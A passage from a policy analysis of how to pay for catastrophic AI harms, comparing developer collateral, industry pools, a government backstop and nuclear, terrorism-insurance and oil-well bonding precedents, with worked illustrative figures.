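Developers might take more risks if they expected rivals to help pay for the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible developer exhaust its own money first. If that developer were as rich as Anthropic, the others might pay nothing until the damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. This rule could also destroy a developer whose engineers were needed to limit further harm. Friedman proposes two alternatives, which are to start the shared payments at a fixed dollar amount or to treat them as loans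 that the responsible developer must repay.

The proposal sets no dollar limit on what the other developers could owe. A $24 billion bill might bankrupt a second developer, leaving the other three or the victims to bear its share. State guaranty funds usually avoid this by limiting each insurer's yearly payment, often to about 2% of its premiums. If each of the four developers paid 2% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $1.4 billion a year, they would take about 14 years to cover an $80 billion shortfall.

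Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, there will be little unpaid liability to share.

### What nuclear operators owe after an accident

The Price–Anderson Act makes US nuclear operators share losses but limits how much each can owe. If an accident costs more than the site's $500 million of insurance, every operator of a large reactor pays part of the excess, whoever caused it. Since October 2023, the limit has been about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million due in any one year. With roughly 95 reactors taking part, operators could owe about $15 billion in total. Trout and colleagues put the total at about $13 billion, which is closer to what the previous limit would have produced.

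This arrangement costs operators very little in a normal year, because they keep their money until an accident happens. But victims may have to wait, because the yearly limit would hold the industry's payments to about $2.3 billion a year. A $10 billion accident would take about four years to cover unless someone lent the money. No US accident has yet required these payments.

The Act also limits the industry's total liability to the insurance and the shared payments. If an accident costs more, Congress has promised to review the accident and act, but has not promised a particular amount.

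Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If four surviving developers had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $3.75 billion, about 24 times the limit for one reactor. Allen also points out that reactors stand in known places, so officials can easily identify the source of an accident, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. An AI law would have to define when those losses count as one event.

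### A government backstop

Only a government could pay for the largest disasters that still leave people able to claim compensation. Allen recommends that Congress prepare a layered system for AI but wait for better loss data before setting its details. In one version he describes, about $500 million of private insurance would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions and then federal money.

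*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes compulsory insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but its pool would pay for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. Pooling works better for those losses because they are more predictable. However, taxpayers would become involved at a lower level of damage than in Allen's version.

Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers pay a deductible and a share of further losses, and the government pays most of the rest (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). For some events, the Treasury must later recover money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. Recovering money from AI developers after a catastrophe would be less reliable, because the catastrophe could shrink the whole industry.

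Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encourages risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear approach, in which the industry pays substantial amounts before the government does. They suggest the government could require developers to make payments, improve security and disclose more in return for a backstop.

#### What the government should charge

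If the government covered the illustrative developer's losses between $40 billion and $140 billion, a premium priced for the risk would at least equal the average yearly payout. In billions of dollars, that is:

Premium = 0.05 × (140^(1−α) − 40^(1−α)) ÷ (1 − α)

The 0.05 is the developer's yearly incident rate, and α is the tail index.

| Tail index | Average yearly payout |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.9 million |
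| 1.1 | $41 million |
| 0.8 | $149 million |

The highest figure is more than 160 times the lowest, so nobody can calculate the right premium with confidence. But even the highest, $149 million, is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue, so the government could charge it without making the business unaffordable for a large developer. The government would still be relying on taxpayers, because collecting $100 billion at that rate would take about 670 years.

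Carpenter and colleagues suggest improving the estimates with an exercise like the one the Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and makes insurers calculate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 exercise combines a plane attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and a similar exercise for AI would probably be worth its cost. Insurers should have to estimate all the damage, though, because those that have excluded AI from their policies could truthfully report that they would pay nothing.

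The law would also have to say what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides. Allen cites a dispute worth about $1.4 billion over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. It wasn't settled until January 2024.

### A tower for the illustrative developer

Insurers call a stack of layers like this a tower. The tower below starts with the $10.5 billion of collateral from the trial schedule, and the other amounts are invented. It assumes five developers of similar size. To be cautious, it also assumes that victims recover nothing from the responsible developer's other assets.

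| Layer | Who provides the money | Amount | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | The responsible developer | $10.5 billion | First $10.5 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion to $11 billion |
| Mutual fund | All five developers, in advance | $9 billion | $11 billion to $20 billion |
| Payments after the event | The other four developers, $5 billion each | $20 billion | $20 billion to $40 billion |
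| Government backstop | Taxpayers, less any premiums | $100 billion | $40 billion to $140 billion |

The payments for three sizes of disaster, in billions of dollars, are:

| Source | $5 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutual fund | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Other developers | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Government | 0 | 10 | 100 |
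| Unpaid | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The developer pays for all of the $5 billion loss. Of the $50 billion loss, the AI industry and its investors pay $40 billion and taxpayers pay the rest. In the $500 billion loss, victims recover only 28% of their losses, mostly from taxpayers.

The mutual and the other developers cover $29 billion of the $50 billion loss, far more than the bond does. A regulator short of time should therefore focus on designing those two layers well and treat the bond as optional.

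The other developers may pay slowly. If each pays its $5 billion in yearly instalments of $1 billion, collecting the full $20 billion takes five years. The government could pay victims immediately and collect the instalments, but it would bear the risk that a developer stopped paying.

How often each layer would pay depends on the tail index. For the illustrative developer, the table shows the average time between losses that exceed each amount.

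| Loss above | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion (collateral runs out) | 2,200 years | 270 years | 130 years |
| $20 billion (mutual fund runs out) | 8,000 years | 540 years | 220 years |
| $40 billion (government starts paying) | 32,000 years | 1,160 years | 380 years |
| $140 billion (government money runs out) | 390,000 years | 4,600 years | 1,040 years |

With five similar and independent developers, the shared layers would pay about five times as often. If the tail index is 0.8, one of the five would exhaust its collateral about once every 26 years.

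### When several developers fail at once

The tower works best when one developer fails and the others stay healthy. But developers could share a flaw. If such a flaw caused a $50 billion loss at several of them in the same year, the shared money would have to stretch further while fewer companies remained to contribute. In billions of dollars:

| Developers that fail | Total loss | Their collateral and bonds | Mutual fund | Surviving developers | Still to pay |
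|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Two | 100 | 22 | 9 | 15 | 54 |
| Five | 250 | 55 | 9 | 0 | 186 |

Private money covers 80% of the loss when one developer fails but only 26% when all five do. A developer's own collateral does not shrink when other developers fail, which is a strong reason to make it the largest private layer the developer can afford.

The law should start the government backstop when the private layers run out, not at a fixed loss per developer. If the backstop starts then and pays up to $100 billion in total, victims of the five failures are left $86 billion short. If it pays only the part of each developer's loss above $40 billion, it provides $10 billion per developer, and the shortfall is $136 billion.

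Even developers that caused no harm might be unable to pay. A government could order every similar model to shut down, cutting the whole industry's revenue just when payments were due, which is a form of wrong-way risk. If that halved what the surviving developers could pay after a single failure, their layer would shrink from $20 billion to $10 billion.

Clearing houses have a version of this problem. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reports that many other members' losses also exceeded their margin around the time Aas defaulted. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) warns that large banks and clearing houses can weaken each other in a crisis, and says regulators should consider their risks together. Nasdaq Clearing's members could still pay in 2018, but the sums were small for companies such as Statkraft.

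An AI regulator could make the shared payments safer by requiring each developer to back at least the first year's instalment with a letter of credit from a bank outside the technology industry. It should also test the tower against the failure of two or more developers before deciding how much collateral each must post. In the two-developer example, raising each developer's collateral by $10 billion would reduce the amount still to pay from $54 billion to $34 billion, whereas a promise of another $10 billion from each of the other developers might be worth nothing.

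The regulator also needs a rule for refilling the mutual. Nasdaq Clearing gave its members only days to refill their fund, and added about €19 million of its own money to absorb any new loss before theirs. AI developers might need a year or more to replace $9 billion. Until they did, losses from a second catastrophe would reach the surviving developers and the government sooner, so the regulator should meanwhile require more collateral before allowing new model releases.

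## Effects on safety, cost and competition

Collateral could also make disasters less likely by giving a judgment-proof developer more to lose. Whether it does depends on where the money comes from and what the developer can do to get it back.

The developer in the first section has $10 billion of assets and a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. A $200 million safeguard would halve that chance. If the developer moves $5 billion of its own assets into escrow, its owners still have $10 billion to lose, so the safeguard is still worth only $50 million a year to them. The escrow only prevents them from spending that $5 billion before an accident. If they have to add $10 billion of new money, the safeguard is worth $100 million a year to them, which is still only half its cost.

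Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a rule that bars anyone with too few assets from a dangerous activity. The rule keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but doesn't change how anyone who meets the requirement behaves. Shavell contrasts this with a model by Rohan Pitchford, in which owners respond to the requirement by putting more capital into their company, which then takes more care. Pitchford's model probably fits AI better because developers can raise money, but the extra care may be too small to matter.

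As with an assurance bond, the effect is stronger if precautions reduce the requirement. Suppose the regulator cuts the $10 billion of new collateral to $8 billion for a developer that installs the safeguard, and the other $2 billion goes back to its owners. With the 5-percentage-point funding gap used earlier, the yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

| | No safeguard | Safeguard, no discount | Safeguard, $2 billion discount |
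|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' expected loss from an accident | 200 | 100 | 90 |
| Cost of locked-up money | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Safeguard | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 800 | 690 |

The safeguard pays for itself only with the discount.

Shavell finds a similar effect for compulsory insurance. A person with $100,000 of assets gains $100 by cutting the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects care, the same cut gains them $500. But if the insurer can't observe care, insurance makes people less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. A bank that charged every developer the same fee for a letter of credit would create the same problem.

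### Trout's objection

Trout argued in December 2025 that a lack of money at stake isn't the main reason developers take too little care. He asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of them, choosing that sum because it is about the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Anthropic probably couldn't either unless investors gave it more money. OpenAI was borderline, with a $300 billion valuation but an estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought xAI was safer than the other start-ups because Elon Musk backed it.

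Those finances date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026 it had risen to a rate of $68 billion a year, and after its share sale the company had about $228 billion available, so it would now pass the test comfortably. It is less clear whether xAI would pass, because its new parent, SpaceX, may not have to pay xAI's debts.

The update strengthens Trout's case for a $20 billion loss. But he based that figure on how much coverage insurers will sell rather than how much harm AI could do, and a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt Anthropic too.

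He also offers a thought experiment. Would Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion? Trout thinks not, and concludes that other pressures matter at least as much:

- Developers are racing for a huge market, and some of their leaders believe the winner will decide humanity's future.
- Fixing everyday errors wins customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't.
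- Rivals can copy safety research without paying for it.
- One disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company would rather the others paid to prevent it.
- Founders tend to be overconfident, and the one most willing to race ahead is probably the one who most underestimates the danger.

He cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority as evidence of neglect. He says that minimum asset requirements would not reduce the advantages of moving first.

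The thought experiment only appeals to intuition, and it tests a weak version of the policy, in which the company holds the same cash whatever it does. Altman and Musk would have more reason to change course if the requirement rose with each more dangerous model. Even so, the cost could be small compared with what they stand to gain. Under the trial schedule, the extra collateral for a model that tests high for biological misuse would cost Anthropic less than six days' revenue a year. Trout is therefore probably right that collateral alone wouldn't slow the richest developers.

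### Fear of bankruptcy

In the basic judgment-proof model, owners can lose only the company's current assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric pointed out in 2017 that bankruptcy also costs owners the company's future profits. According to Trout's account of their work, the prospect of losing those profits can make a company more careful or less careful, depending on what it thinks is most likely to bankrupt it.

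If the developer with $10 billion of assets also expects future profits worth $50 billion today, its owners have $60 billion to lose. The $200 million safeguard is then worth $300 million a year to them, and they would buy it even without a collateral rule. But if spending the money on safety raises by 0.2 percentage points the chance that the developer falls behind its rivals and fails, it costs the owners another $120 million a year on average, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying.

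In Evans and Gilpatric's model, companies that mainly fear liability can take more care than a company with unlimited funds would, while those that mainly fear commercial failure take less care than the basic model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second group because they spend heavily and have promised investors rapid growth.

Evans and Gilpatric favour asset requirements over insurance for companies in financial trouble. Trout replies that these requirements bring a company closer to failure, because it must close when its assets fall below a set level. He seems right about a start-up that is short of cash, since the yearly cost of collateral would also use up money it needs to survive. A regulator could reduce this danger by letting such a developer restrict its model instead of posting more collateral.

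### Punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil gives liability a larger role. His 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages (payments beyond the victims' losses) for smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. The developer would pay for some of the catastrophic risk while still solvent.

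Suppose a model has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a similar disaster that costs $1 trillion. The risk of the disaster adds $100 million to the average yearly harm. If courts made the developer pay $5 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident, those damages would also average $100 million a year.

Weil's approach, which uses punitive damages, gives even a rich developer a reason to reduce the risk, unlike a flat collateral requirement. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without data, and developers would have more reason to hide near misses. The law would probably have to change too, because US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Collateral could support Weil's approach by ensuring that a small developer could pay the award.

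Trout notes that Weil would prefer compulsory insurance to pay out only after a developer has used up its own assets. The insurance would then protect victims without reducing what the developer has to lose.

### Evidence from oil and gas wells

Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to compulsory financial cover comes from Texas, where a 2001 law made oil and gas producers post a bond or other security against environmental costs. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this timing to compare companies that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't yet need them.

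The main results, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, are:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of companies leaving the industry in a year | From about 10% to 16% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among companies that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

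Small companies left most often. About 28% of the smallest fifth left in 2002, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

The evidence on exits is stronger than that on accidents. Boomhower could measure violations and blowouts only by comparing the years before and after the law passed, and the blowout records were statewide rather than by company. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was still 51%.

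The results support both Shavell and Trout. As Shavell's model predicts, the requirement drove out companies that were short of money. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), those with the worst environmental records left altogether. Some that stayed also improved, probably in part because insurers set premiums according to each company's finances and safety record. But large drillers' violations hardly changed. If rich AI developers respond the same way, most of the safety gain would come from smaller ones. The comparison is loose, though, because Texas had thousands of producers with fairly predictable costs, whereas frontier AI has a few developers and no record of catastrophes.

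A collateral requirement has little effect if it is too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* cites a GAO finding that in 2019 the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well on federal land, while restoring a site cost $20,000 to $145,000. In 2024 the Interior Department raised the minimum bond for a company's wells across a state from $25,000 to $500,000.

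Small producers objected, and one said in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) that money tied up in bonds would leave less for plugging old wells. Trout makes the same point about financial distress. In June 2026 the department announced a return to $25,000, according to the Grant County Beat's *Interior Announces Reforms For Federal Bonding Costs and Waste Rules* (2026). An AI requirement that small developers couldn't afford might be reversed just as quickly.

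Utah takes a more targeted approach, requiring companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells to post larger bonds while letting lower-risk companies keep paying lower rates (Environmental Defense Fund, *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*, 2026).

### The cost of locked-up money

If a developer's funding costs 5 percentage points more than its collateral earns, posting $10 billion of collateral costs it $500 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a start-up could not.

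| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter 2026 pace | $68 billion | 0.7% |
| An invented mid-sized developer | $5 billion | 10% |
| A developer at the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 | $500 million | 100% |
| A start-up the size of Cohere in mid-2025 | $100 million | 500% |

The real difference would be larger, because lenders charge small companies more. At a 15-point gap, the same collateral would cost the start-up $1.5 billion a year, if it could raise the $10 billion. Five points may be too high for a large developer, because investors should accept a lower return on money held in Treasury bonds than on money spent on chips, although they would still want compensation for the risk of losing the collateral.

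### Which developers would stay out

Keeping a developer out is useful if its model would do more harm than good, but a collateral rule can also keep out developers whose models would do more good than harm. Shavell illustrates this with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. A third of companies would gain 15 and should go ahead, while the others would gain 5 and shouldn't. Requiring 50 units of assets deters the second group, because each company then expects to pay at least 5 in damages, but it also excludes companies in the first group that have less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 would cost 10, so companies in the first group with only 10 units could take part.

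Shavell concludes that the best asset requirement is always below the possible harm. If companies can raise more assets, as AI developers can, the best requirement is higher but usually still below the possible harm. Insurance would burden new companies less, but insurers won't sell enough of it for AI.

In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh conclude that it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from an activity completely when they control the size of an accident instead of its probability. AI developers control both, since better testing makes an incident less likely and a quick shutdown limits the damage. Excluding judgment-proof developers may therefore be right for the most dangerous models, but developers of harmless models should be able to start with little or no collateral.

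The form of the collateral affects competition too. Trout expects large technology companies to cover catastrophic AI risks through insurers they own, leaving smaller rivals exposed or paying very high premiums. A regulator that accepted such insurance as collateral would add to the large companies' advantage. Having fewer developers might reduce racing, but it would also leave more customers depending on each model and fewer companies to share the cost of a disaster.

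### Selling the risk and moving away

Oil companies can avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to a company that is likely to go bankrupt. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value companies. Transferred wells later produced about as much as other wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

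Companies don't always sell old wells to avoid plugging them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* explains that a small company with lower costs can also keep an old well profitable for longer. But the University of Michigan's Ford School says that states often require too little security to make companies plug their wells.

An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a thinly funded company, or have a new subsidiary train the next one. The group rule from derivatives would cover the subsidiary but not an independent buyer. The regulator should therefore keep the seller's collateral until the buyer posts the same amount, and keep the seller liable for copies stolen before the sale.

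Moving abroad would help a developer only if the rule depended on where developers were based. If the rule covered everyone who sold AI services in the United States, Anthropic would have to give up its US customers to avoid a cost of less than 1% of its revenue. A single state would have less power because the company might stop selling there. If a state accounted for 1% of Anthropic's sales, the company would receive about $680 million a year from it, not much more than the $500 million cost of the collateral. A rule based on sales would not cover a foreign developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research.

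### Developers who give models away

A developer that publishes its model's weights for free may have no revenue to pay for collateral, even though it can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The trial schedule is harsh on such developers. For example, a university's model might be large enough to need testing but test low for all three perils, offering little more help than existing tools. The university would still have to post $2.6 billion, which is 2% of the $65 billion total for the reference disasters, doubled because the weights are open. Posting that collateral would cost $130 million a year.

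The schedule therefore needs a zero rate for models that add no measurable danger to what is already freely available. The regulator should compare each model with what was available on a fixed date. Otherwise, developers could publish a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, and never post collateral.

Collecting collateral before release works only for developers within the regulator's reach. The regulator could forbid domestic websites from hosting foreign models whose developers haven't posted collateral, but users could still get copies elsewhere. The rule would mostly restrain domestic publishers, and the public would remain exposed to models from abroad.

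### Collateral as a licence or a ceiling

A developer that has posted billions of dollars in collateral might feel that it has paid for the right to take risks. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. The experiment shows that a payment can weaken a sense of obligation, but the fines were only a few dollars, so it is weak evidence about companies with billions at stake.

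A legal cap on damages is a more serious danger. Developers might accept collateral only if Congress limited their liability to the amount posted, and the Price–Anderson Act already limits what the nuclear industry owes. If Anthropic faced the same risk of a $100 billion accident as the developer in the first example, it could pay in full, so the $200 million safeguard would be worth $500 million a year to it. If the law capped its liability at the trial schedule's $10.5 billion, the safeguard would be worth only about $53 million a year. A company with over $200 billion would then have almost as little reason to buy the safeguard as one with $10 billion.

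Derivatives rules do not limit liability to the margin posted. If a bank holds €12 million of margin and loses €20 million when its counterparty defaults, it can still claim the other €8 million in bankruptcy. BP also kept paying beyond the $20 billion trust it set up after the Deepwater Horizon spill, which cost it about $65 billion in total. An AI law should state that collateral is a minimum, that posting it is no defence against a negligence claim, and that regulators can still block a dangerous model whose developer has posted the full amount.
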